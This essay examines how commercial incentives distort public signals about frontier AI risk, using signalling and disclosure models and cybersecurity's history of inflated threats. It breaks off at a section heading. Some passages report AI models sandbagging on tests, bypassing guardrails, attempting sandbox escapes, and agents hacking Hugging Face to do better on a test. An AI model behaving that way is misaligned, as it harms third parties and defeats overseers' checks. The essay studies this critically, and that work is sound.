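# How commercial incentives distort public signals about frontier AI risk

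## Who makes claims about AI risk, and what a claim can tell an observer

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies sell access to their models and also supply most of what the public knows about how dangerous the models are. With a major release, they usually publish a system card, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it added. Their executives talk about catastrophe in public, and the companies sometimes hold a product back and call the delay a precaution. All of these are risk signals, which are statements, silences, documents or actions from which outsiders infer how dangerous an AI system is.

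A sender can distort a risk signal by inflating the risk, making it appear larger than the sender's own evidence supports, or by deflating it, making it appear smaller. Both definitions measure a claim against what the sender knew at the time, so a company that warns in good faith of a disaster that never comes has not inflated the risk. The definitions are hard to apply because outsiders can rarely see the sender's evidence.

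### What developers know and outsiders do not

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey written with guidance from over 100 experts, reports that developers share little about their training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. Outsiders cannot make up for the missing information by building their own model, because a state-of-the-art one costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

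Developers also run models that nobody else can use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one, which it called Model 2. The model appeared to be stronger than anything the company sold, and staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November more than two dozen unnamed sources were describing unreleased models at both Anthropic and OpenAI as far more powerful than the public ones. Occasionally the public sees something such a model has produced. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians can check the proof, but they cannot check how the model behaves when it has access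 to the company's servers.

The law does little to make internal use visible to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most duties begin when a company releases a model to the public. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) found that neither the California statute nor the EU's code of practice specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose. The paper proposes its own list, which includes how long models work without a human steering them and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

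*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had bypassed guardrails, escaped from sandboxes (sealed test environments) or otherwise misbehaved. Unnamed sources told Mills that many of these incidents had not become public.

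Even an outside review may depend on what the company reports. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the dangers of its models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A reader has to know all this to judge how much weight to give the review. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, wrote of its progress in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", but for now outsiders have to take a good deal on faith.

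Developers have more evidence about the risks of their models than anyone else, but still not enough, so they are not necessarily withholding a known answer. Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.

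### Capability, hazard and risk

People use three words almost interchangeably in this debate, and a good deal of distortion gets in through the confusion.

A capability is what a system can do, and how well, under given conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account from earlier work, in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word "tried" matters because a model can perform below its abilities on a test. Researchers have observed this in experiments and call it sandbagging.

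A hazard is the harm a capability could cause. Risk combines how likely that harm is with how severe it would be. Marginal risk is often the most useful quantity for deciding whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues define it as the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

Suppose a model has the capability to find unknown flaws in software that hospitals use. The hazard is that someone exploits a flaw and shuts down a hospital. The risk depends on facts that have little to do with the model: whether attackers can get hold of it, whether the flaw is reachable from outside the hospital's network, whether the software's maker fixes the flaw first, and whether attackers already had easier ways in. A company can therefore describe the flaws accurately and still leave its listeners with a badly wrong idea of the danger.

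*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that developers commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk, partly because capability is what they know how to measure. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that a risk estimate also needs an account of how a hazard leads to harm, how likely that harm is, and how large it would be. Nobody does this well yet. Tests struggle to imitate the fuzzy goals and messy surroundings of real tasks, which is why *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link between test results and real-world harm as an unsolved problem.

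An observer can be wrongly reassured as easily as wrongly alarmed. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. A company that published only those scores would have reported them truthfully without revealing the increase in harmful errors.

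Model 2 shows how a capability claim can become a risk claim when it is repeated. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. An automatically generated summary in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), said Anthropic was withholding the model because of increased concerns over misalignment (an AI acting against human intentions) and cybersecurity. The summary was accurate about capability, but its claim about danger contradicted the only explanation Anthropic had given. That explanation also comes from an interested party, and outsiders cannot confirm it either.

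Counts of incidents need the same care. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs, in experiments where the task had no other solution. At that rate, 200,000 such runs would produce 3,000 escape attempts. Mills noted that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. A small percentage can therefore become tens of thousands of incidents, and nobody has so far tied most of them to real-world harm. Some incidents were still serious. In one, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated and hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. A reader can't learn from the total alone how many incidents were like that.

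Risk can also rise without an increase in capability. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

### Lying, selection, bias and error

When a risk claim turns out to be wrong, there are at least three possible explanations other than lying, and they are probably more common. People usually accuse the speaker of lying, but a false claim is a lie only if the speaker believed it was false, which outsiders can seldom prove.

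A sender can report selectively without saying anything false, by publishing the alarming test and leaving out the dull one, or the reverse. Anthropic's August report ran to 186 pages and contained a good deal that embarrassed the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counted this in its favour, provided that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". That condition is right, but readers cannot confirm from the report, however long it is, that the company has met it.

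Sincere bias is harder to detect than lying, because the speaker believes the claim. Executives whose wealth depends on a product have reason to believe its dangers are manageable, and employees who joined a company because they feared AI have reason to believe their fears were justified. Several employees of frontier developers told Mills that their executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. They may be right, but an observer cannot tell from the complaint alone which group judges the risks more accurately.

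Honest error is the remaining case, and Anthropic supplied a likely example. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had the filters switched off for eleven months of conversations with contractors, 133 million exchanges in all. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). After noticing it, the company disclosed it and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. If that account is accurate, the February verdict was too favourable but not deflation, because the company lacked the evidence that would have corrected it.

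Often an observer cannot tell these cases apart. METR also reviewed the February report's section on AI systems automating research, this time with access to some non-public material. Anthropic had put the catastrophic risk at "very low", but according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The risk may have been very low anyway, and the review does not establish whether the company overreached out of self-interest or simply argued badly.

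### Who speaks, and who is listening

Developers have the most information to share and a great deal at stake. Their rivals can gain by calling a competitor reckless or its warnings a stunt. Security vendors sell protection against the threats they describe. Investors own shares in some of these companies and have bet against others. Independent evaluators, such as METR or the UK AI Security Institute, test models from outside the developer. They have better access than most outsiders but depend on developers for it. Critics, including academics, campaigners and journalists, have no model to sell but do have reputations, funding and readers to think of. Interests like these give people a reason to make a claim whether or not the claim is true.

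The audiences are just as mixed. Customers want to know whether a product is powerful and safe to use. Investors want to know who is ahead. Regulators are deciding whether to intervene, competitors whether to speed up, and potential recruits where to work. A developer cannot address one of these groups in public without the others hearing. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a company disclosing that it has moved much of its computing power to internal use. Outside experts learn something about how fast the company is automating its own research, but so do competitors, who may feel compelled to accelerate. A disclosure that models work with little human oversight could prompt regulators to intervene, while evidence of good safeguards may reassure the company's board and safety staff.

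In a document about risk, Anthropic revealed that it had a stronger model, Model 2, and was using it. A regulator could read this as a caution and a shareholder as good news. One analyst told Axios that by not pausing internally, the company would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work). The warning that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could also be read in both ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described that model's test scores as a "striking leap".

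### The likelihood ratio

Despite all these motives, claims from interested parties still carry information. An observer needs to ask how much more often this sender would make this claim if it were true than if it were false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the signal if the danger is real by its probability if the danger is not real.

In a hypothetical case, an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous in a specific way, such as letting unskilled criminals break into hospitals. The developer is eager to warn because warnings bring it attention, so it issues one 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not. It then issues a warning about this model.

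Among 1,000 such models, the danger would be real in 200, and the company would warn about 180 of those. It would also warn about 480 of the 800 models where the danger is not real. Of the 660 warnings, 180 would be correct, so a warning raises the observer's estimate that the danger is real only from 20% to about 27%. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5.

A more sparing company also warns 90% of the time when the danger is real, but only 10% of the time when it is not. It would issue 180 correct warnings and 80 false ones. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the observer's estimate of the probability of danger to about 69%, even though the wording could be identical to the other company's.

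This arithmetic is quicker with odds. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of 1.5 to 4 for the eager company and 9 to 4 for the sparing one.

| Company | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 60% | about 27% | about 6% |
| Sparing | 90% | 10% | about 69% | about 3% |

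An observer can also learn from a company's silence. The eager company stays quiet about 20 of the 200 dangerous models and 320 of the 800 harmless ones, so when it says nothing about a model, the chance that the model is dangerous is 20 in 340, or about 6%. The observer learns more from its silence than from its warning, because a company that likes to warn is quiet less often. Weighted by how often each occurs, the 27% chance of danger after a warning and the 6% chance after silence average to the original 20%, so an observer who becomes more worried in both cases has made a mistake.

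An observer can learn something from a company's silence only if they know the company had something it could have disclosed. Nobody outside Anthropic could have drawn a conclusion from its silence about Model 2 before learning that Model 2 existed.

A company's motives affect the calculation only through the two rates. A completely honest company with poor tests might warn about 60% of real dangers and 40% of imaginary ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1.5, the same as the eager company's, so an observer should adjust their estimate of the risk just as slightly after its warnings. The company's honesty doesn't help the observer much because its tests are poor at telling real dangers from imaginary ones.

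One statement can also have different likelihood ratios for different claims. Suppose a developer announces that its model has found a thousand serious software flaws and gives the details to the firms that maintain the software. The developer would be unlikely to say this if it were false, since the firms would soon find out, so the announcement is strong evidence of capability. But the developer might make the same announcement whether or not criminals could ever use the flaws to cause a disaster. Its likelihood ratio for the claim about risk could therefore be close to 1, in which case it should barely change the observer's estimate of that risk.

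In real cases, the observer has to estimate figures like the 90% and the 60% from the sender's record and incentives. Formal models of communication describe how incentives shape what a sender chooses to say.

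## When a claim from an interested party carries information

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Much of what executives say about AI risk in interviews fits this description. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still carry information if the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's.

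### Cheap talk

In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both. The sender could be a developer that knows how dangerous its new AI model is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The receiver could be a regulator choosing how strongly to respond, on the same scale. The regulator wants the response to match the danger, but the developer wants it to be stronger by a fixed amount, b, perhaps because strict rules would burden its smaller rivals more.

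Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (1999) gives the standard version in formulas. If θ is the danger and y is the response, the regulator loses (y − θ)² and the developer loses (y − θ − b)². Before hearing anything, the regulator considers every level of danger from 0 to 1 equally likely.

With b = 0.1, the regulator cannot rely on exact figures from the developer. If it believed every figure, a developer whose model had a danger of 0.3 would announce 0.4 and get the response it wanted. If the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would announce 0.5.

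Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose the developer says only "low" or "high", and the regulator takes "low" to mean a danger below 0.3 and "high" to mean one above it. The regulator's best response is the midpoint of each range, 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". At a danger of exactly 0.3, the developer would like a response of 0.4. That is 0.25 away from both responses, so the developer does not care which message it sends. It prefers the weaker response when the danger is lower than 0.3 and the stronger one when it is higher. The developer therefore never gains by lying, and the regulator is right to believe both messages.

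An even split would not work. If the two ranges met at 0.5, the responses would be 0.25 and 0.75. A developer with a danger of 0.45 would want a response of 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would say "high" when the truth was "low".

In general, each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. At the boundary between two ranges, the developer wants a response b above the boundary, so it is indifferent between the two available responses only if that point is halfway between them. The halfway point is above the boundary by a quarter of the difference in widths, so the difference must be 4b. With b = 0.1, the widths differ by 0.4 and add up to 1, so they must be 0.3 and 0.7. A third range would not fit, because the upper two alone would have to be more than 0.4 and 0.8 wide. Once b reaches 0.25, a second range would have to be at least 1 wider than the first. Only one range is then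 possible, so the developer's claim carries no information.

The table shows the most informative outcome for several levels of bias. The last column gives the likelihood ratio that the developer's most alarming message provides for the claim that the danger is above 0.5.

| Developer's bias (b) | Ranges it can convey | Reduction in the regulator's expected loss | Likelihood ratio of the top message |
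|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 81% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 27% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 or more | 0–1 | 0% | 1 |

A small bias makes a developer's claims less precise, and a large enough bias makes them uninformative. When a developer wants a stronger response than the danger warrants, the narrow ranges are at the lower end of the scale, so it conveys more by saying "low" than by saying "high". The pattern reverses for a developer with a bias of −0.1, which wants a weaker response than the danger warrants. The split moves to 0.7, so a warning places the danger in the top 30% of the scale instead of the top 70%.

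Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model divides the scale into ranges like these. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could gain by changing its own part. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. There is always one equilibrium in which the regulator ignores everything the developer says, so the developer says whatever it likes. The figures in the table are therefore an upper limit on what the regulator can learn.

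In the model, everyone knows which way the sender leans and how far. A frontier developer's leaning is often unclear, because the company may want to impress investors with an AI system's power and reassure regulators about it. A listener who cannot tell which motive is stronger would not know whether to read "high" as above 0.3 or above 0.7.

It also assumes that the sender knows the truth, but developers are often unsure how dangerous their models are, perhaps partly by choice. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models a sender who decides how much to learn before speaking, when learning is costly. Such a sender studies the matter in less detail instead of learning everything and withholding some of it. A developer in that position would have no embarrassing result to conceal, because it would never have run the detailed test.

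### Verifiable disclosure

Sometimes a developer can support a claim with evidence, such as details of a software flaw that the program's maintainers can reproduce. This is verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that a seller with rational customers will reveal everything, including bad news.

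Grossman's example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or write "at least" some number on it, but may not lie. Buyers conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because the seller would have labelled it if it held any apples. They conclude that a box labelled "at least six" holds exactly six, because the seller would have written "at least seven" if it held seven. The seller can therefore do no better than state the true number.

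Safety tests could work the same way. Suppose a model gets a score between 0 and 100, where higher is safer and every score is equally likely, and everyone knows the developer has the result. If no developer published, listeners would assume a score of 50 for every model, so every developer with a score above 50 would publish to correct them. Silence would then mean a score below 50, or 25 on average, so developers with scores between 25 and 50 would publish too. The average for those still silent would fall to 12.5, and more would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when listeners treat silence as a score of zero.

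In Milgrom's proof, a seller can always disclose everything, so it never makes a report that leaves buyers with a lower estimate than full disclosure would. Rational buyers are right on average, so they could overestimate some sellers only by underestimating others. Since no seller is underestimated, every estimate must match what full disclosure would have produced.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Grossman requires that anyone can check the seller's statement afterwards for free. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world does not qualify, because nobody can settle what "best" means. The same problem arises when a developer calls a model its safest yet. Milgrom assumes that buyers can also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and concedes that this is extreme.

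Outsiders can rarely verify that statement about a frontier developer, because they do not know which tests it ran. Suppose listeners think there is only a 50% chance that the developer in the example has a score. A developer with a bad score can then hide among those with no score. In equilibrium, developers publish scores above about 41 and conceal the rest. Listeners who hear nothing estimate the score at 41, a weighted average of the expected scores for untested models (50) and models with concealed scores (about 21). A developer with a score of 30 does better by staying silent, even though the listeners have reasoned correctly.

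This problem shrinks slowly as listeners become more certain that the developer has a score. If they are 90% sure, the developer hides the worst 24% of scores. If they are 99% sure, it still hides the worst 9%, which may be the scores that matter most for catastrophic risks. Developers could reduce the problem by publicly listing every test before running it, because listeners would then notice a missing result.

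Publishing a test score can also harm the developer, by revealing technical details that help attackers or information that helps competitors. If that harm is as large as the value of 10 points on the scale, scores below 20 stay hidden even when everyone knows that the test took place. Observers then infer that silent developers scored 10 on average, so a developer with a score of 20 would gain exactly as much from publishing as it would lose. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models warnings that spur on a competitor and finds that more advanced laboratories stay silent more often.

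Unravelling also depends on listeners agreeing about what counts as bad news, as Grossman's buyers do because they all want more apples. Suppose a model scores 80 on a test of hacking ability, and listeners would assume 50 if the developer published nothing. A customer looking for a security tool would think better of the developer for the 80, and a regulator might think worse of it. If the developer cannot tell which reaction will dominate, and the possible gain equals the possible loss, it expects no benefit from publishing. The same is true for a developer whose model scores 20. Silence then no longer suggests a bad result, and sceptical listeners have no worst case to assume.

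Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the seller reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer runs 20 tests, with scores scattered evenly between 0 and 100, and its readers can absorb three. The best three scores would be about 95, 90 and 86, although the average of all 20 is 50. A reader who knows there were 20 tests can allow for this by assuming that the other 17 scores were no higher than 86, but one who thinks there were only three will badly overrate the model. The same problem arises with long system cards, even complete ones, because most people see only a summary or a headline.

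Grossman and Milgrom assume that an interested party cannot lie, while Crawford and Sobel assume that it can lie without penalty. Most corporate statements fall between these cases, since a company that lies may face a lawsuit or lose its customers' trust. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, analyses senders who can lie but are penalised for it.

### Costly signals

A company that cannot prove a claim can sometimes support it by taking an action that would be too expensive if it did not believe the claim. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) used education as an example to work out when such an action is informative.

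In the model, some workers produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education does not make workers more productive, but y units of it cost a less productive worker y in money and effort, and a more productive worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

A less productive worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, which is less than the basic wage of 1 if y* is above 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 if y* is below 2. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers gain by meeting it. The signal works because convincing the employer raises either worker's wage by 1, while meeting the requirement costs more than 1 only for the less productive worker.

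An action is credible only if an insincere sender would lose more than it gained by taking it, and a sincere sender would still find it worthwhile. A large expense alone is therefore not enough.

Suppose a developer delays a model and says the model is dangerous. The delay costs $300 million in sales, and convincing the public is worth $200 million in attention and government contracts. A developer that thinks its model is harmless would lose $100 million by pretending, so it releases the model. A developer that believes its own warning expects an immediate release to cost it $250 million in accidents and lawsuits. Because waiting avoids that loss, the delay costs this developer $50 million, which is less than the $200 million it gains by convincing the public, so it waits. Observers can infer from the delay that the developer believes what it says.

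If convincing the public were worth $400 million, both developers would wait, so the delay would prove nothing. The same would happen if the model were not ready for sale and the delay therefore cost only $100 million.

Spence also found uninformative equilibria of this kind. Suppose half the workers are less productive, and employers pay 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone with less. Both groups then study, because even the less productive workers end up with 1.1 after the cost of their education, which is more than the 1 they would get without it. Since everyone has the qualification, employers can't use it to identify the more productive workers. Safety policies could become similarly uninformative if every developer published one because not having one would look bad.

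Even a difference in costs may not be enough to make a signal informative. If workers could buy only one or three units of education, less productive workers would also be willing to buy one unit, and three would cost more productive workers more than they gained. A developer that could choose only between a token delay and cancellation would have the same difficulty proving its sincerity.

Grossman proposed warranties for cases where buyers cannot verify quality. A buyer cannot easily judge how well a car is built but can see when it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay for breakdowns. Buyers will suspect poor quality if a seller offers less than full cover. AI developers could similarly accept liability for harm their models cause, but the promise would be weakest for the largest risks, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

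Spence's model is hard to apply to AI because outsiders seldom know what a delay costs a developer or what the developer expects to gain from it. Spence's employer can learn by hiring many workers and seeing how they perform, but there are only a few frontier developers, and observers may never find out whether a model that a company held back would have done harm. Even a sincere delay reveals only what the developer believes, and that belief may rest on poor tests.

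In another respect, developers have more reason to be truthful than Spence's workers, who look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation. Frontier developers issue warnings repeatedly, and a false alarm can make the next warning less credible. This gives them some reason for restraint even when they lose nothing directly by issuing a warning.

### When senders disagree

Courts and newspapers try to find the truth by hearing from both sides. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts examined whether this works when the parties can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result in *Competition in Persuasion*: the parties together reveal all the information if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. For instance, a developer would publish the reassuring tests and a campaigner the alarming ones.

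Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows both the relevant issues and what the parties want. Such a listener can treat a single party's silence with suspicion, which pushes that party to disclose through unravelling. If the listener lacks either the sophistication or the knowledge, competition is not generally enough.

The campaigner in the example also needs to have the alarming test results. A critic without access to the model can answer the developer's evidence only with claims that others can't verify.

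Krishna and Morgan modeled two experts, with opposed or similar biases, whose statements are all cheap talk. Both know the truth, and the second hears the first before speaking. If both lean in the same direction, the listener learns no more from the two together than from the less biased one alone. Suppose a developer that benefits somewhat from alarm issues a warning, and a security vendor that benefits more repeats it. In this model the vendor's agreement adds no information, and a regulator would be wrong to count it as independent confirmation.

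Experts with opposite leanings are more useful. Even when neither would reveal anything alone, together they can reveal the exact truth over part of the scale. A single exchange never reveals it over the whole scale, but a longer debate with rebuttals may, according to the published version of *A model of expertise* (2001). The 1999 version warns that if both experts have extreme enough biases, the listener learns nothing from them, separately or together. A regulator would therefore learn nothing from a debate between someone who would call any model an extinction threat and someone who would call any warning marketing.

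The value of a second opinion also depends on whether the experts know about each other. Krishna and Morgan point out that a second opinion would certainly help the listener if neither expert knew the other was advising. But hawks may take a more extreme position when they know that doves are also advising. Arguments about AI risk mostly take place in public, where each side can adjust its claims to the other's.

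Commercial rivals can also share interests. Two frontier developers may disagree loudly about whose model is more dangerous while both benefit if investors believe that frontier models are powerful, so their agreement on that point is weak evidence. They may also both prefer to keep quiet about a weakness that their models share. If nobody who has the evidence wants it known, the condition for full disclosure fails, even if the companies compete fiercely for customers.

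## Exaggerated threats in the information-security market

Companies that sell computer security have been warning the public about invisible dangers for decades. Other people have since checked some of the older claims, so the companies' record is a useful guide to claims about frontier AI, where such checking has hardly begun.

### Why alarm sells

Buyers of security products have a problem that Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using second-hand cars. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $2,000 and half are worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which are which. A buyer will offer $1,500 at most. Nobody sells a good car for that, so buyers who realize this expect a bad one and offer $1,000. The good cars disappear from the market, even though some people would have paid $2,000 for one.

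Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, applied this argument to security products in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), and he and Tyler Moore developed it in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). Any vendor can claim that its software is secure. Buyers have no reason to believe the claim, so they won't pay extra for secure software. Khalid adds in *Using Economic Theory to Dissect Cyber Espionage* that good providers lack standard measures or outside evaluations to prove their quality, and that small firms rely on brand names instead.

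Buyers learn little about a security product from using it. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, and a good product halves that chance. About 98 out of 100 firms without the product will get through the year unharmed, compared with about 99 out of 100 firms with it. Nearly every customer will go the year without a serious attack, whether the product works, does nothing or was never needed.

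The same example shows how a vendor gains from exaggerating the risk. If an attack costs $1 million, a product that halves a 2% annual risk saves $10,000 a year on average. If the vendor persuades the customer that the risk is 10%, the same product seems to save $50,000. The customer often has to rely on the vendor for the attack figures too, because the vendor's software monitors thousands of networks while the customer sees only its own.

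Competition does little to correct this, because a vendor that publicised a low attack rate would hurt its own sales along with its rivals'.

Firms may still spend too little on security, because others bear some of the damage from their carelessness. Khalid's example is NotPetya, a 2017 attack that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to shipping and drug companies around the world. It did more than $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, and hardly any of that fell on the software's maker. Exaggerated warnings could therefore push total spending closer to the right level, but buyers with a false picture of the threat will tend to buy the wrong defences.

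### How one answer becomes $10 billion

An ordinary survey can produce an enormous estimate of the cost of cybercrime by accident, so vendors seldom need to invent one. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains how this happens. If a survey of 1,000 people stands for a population of 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One person who reports a $50,000 loss therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate, whether or not the loss happened.

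In an opinion poll, mistakes in one direction tend to offset mistakes in the other. They can't do so here, because a victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by $500 at most but can overstate it without limit. In a 2006 identity-theft survey of nearly 5,000 people by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), analysts threw out two answers that looked wrong. Those two answers alone would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total. (The "sex" in the paper's title comes from surveys in which men report several times as many partners as women do, which is impossible on average. A few men with very large claims account for most of the gap.)

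Survey estimates are even less reliable for rare crimes. In one survey of 4,000 people, 4.25% had suffered identity theft, and 1.7% of those victims blamed phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. The phishing estimate therefore rested on about three people. Florêncio and Herley also point out that if 1% of the population has suffered a crime and another 1% habitually makes things up, half of the reported losses may be invented. A larger survey would not fix this, because the number of false reports would grow along with the number of real ones.

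An honest survey can also underestimate losses by missing the few victims who lost the most. A random sample of 1,000 American households has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any of the richest 0.01%, who hold roughly 11% of the country's wealth, and cybercrime losses are often more concentrated than wealth. The FTC's estimates of identity theft losses went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008, and the crime itself is unlikely to have changed that much. But vendors have little reason to publicise a survey that missed the large losses, so the published figures are probably too high on average, even if the surveys as a whole are not.

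Florêncio and Herley concluded that nobody should trust the cybercrime surveys then available. Both worked for Microsoft, whose software criminals often targeted, so their employer had some reason to welcome lower figures. This matters less than it would for most claims, because anyone can redo the multiplication. They also suggested that readers discard any estimate published without the median loss as well as the mean. In one set of complaints to the US Internet Crime Complaint Center, the mean was $5,580 and the median $575, which suggests that a few people accounted for most of the money.

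### The trillion-dollar estimate

The most famous figure in this literature came from McAfee, which sells antivirus software. In January 2009 it published a report based on a survey of more than 800 technology executives. The executives' companies estimated losing $4.6 billion of intellectual property in a year and spending about $600 million repairing breaches. In the press release, McAfee projected from these numbers that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion, nearly 200 times what the respondents had reported. The report did not include this projection. Anderson, who had contributed to the report, told ProPublica in 2012 that he would have objected if he had known about the projection.

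By then, others had repeated the $1 trillion figure with different meanings. In March 2009 AT&T's security chief, Edward Amoroso, told the US Senate that it was the revenue of cybercriminals. In a speech that May, President Obama used it as the value of stolen intellectual property. In 2012 Keith Alexander, then director of the National Security Agency, attributed the figure to McAfee and described it as money spent on clean-up. Victims' losses, criminals' income and clean-up spending are unlikely all to equal $1 trillion. Florêncio and Herley found other estimates from the same couple of years as low as $560 million.

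McAfee later commissioned more careful studies from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which in 2014 put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at more than $400 billion a year. By 2020 the estimates in that series had passed $1 trillion. The later estimates do not vindicate the 2009 figure, because McAfee published it without adequate evidence.

Anderson and seven colleagues tried a different method in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the study after an earlier report, by the security contractor Detica with the Cabinet Office, put the annual cost to the country at £27 billion. For each type of crime, Anderson's group tried to separate what criminals took, what victims lost in other ways and what everyone spent on defence, and it refused to produce a single total.

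"Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime" found that old crimes that had moved online, such as tax and welfare fraud, cost each citizen a few hundred pounds a year, while payment-card fraud cost a few tens of pounds. Criminals took only tens of pence per citizen from purely digital crimes, but the indirect and defence costs were at least ten times as large. One network of hijacked computers sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its owners around $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on blocking spam. The paper concluded that governments should spend less on anticipating such crimes and more on catching the people who commit them. That advice would benefit the police far more than antivirus companies.

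Their figures are also rough. The group had good data for some crimes and almost none for others, and it sometimes estimated British losses as 5% of worldwide losses, because Britain made up about 5% of the world economy. But readers can see which numbers are guesses and can replace one without discarding the rest. When Anderson and a partly new team repeated the exercise in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), the orders of magnitude had barely changed. They also reported that about half of all property crime now took place online, so doubting the trillion-dollar figure doesn't mean concluding that the problem is small.

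Large round numbers remain hard to get out of circulation. Khalid's paper is about how poor information distorts the security market, yet it opens by repeating, without examination, a forecast by the publisher Cybersecurity Ventures that cybercrime would cost the world $10.5 trillion by 2025. That would be close to a tenth of the world's economic output that year.

### Threat inflation in Washington

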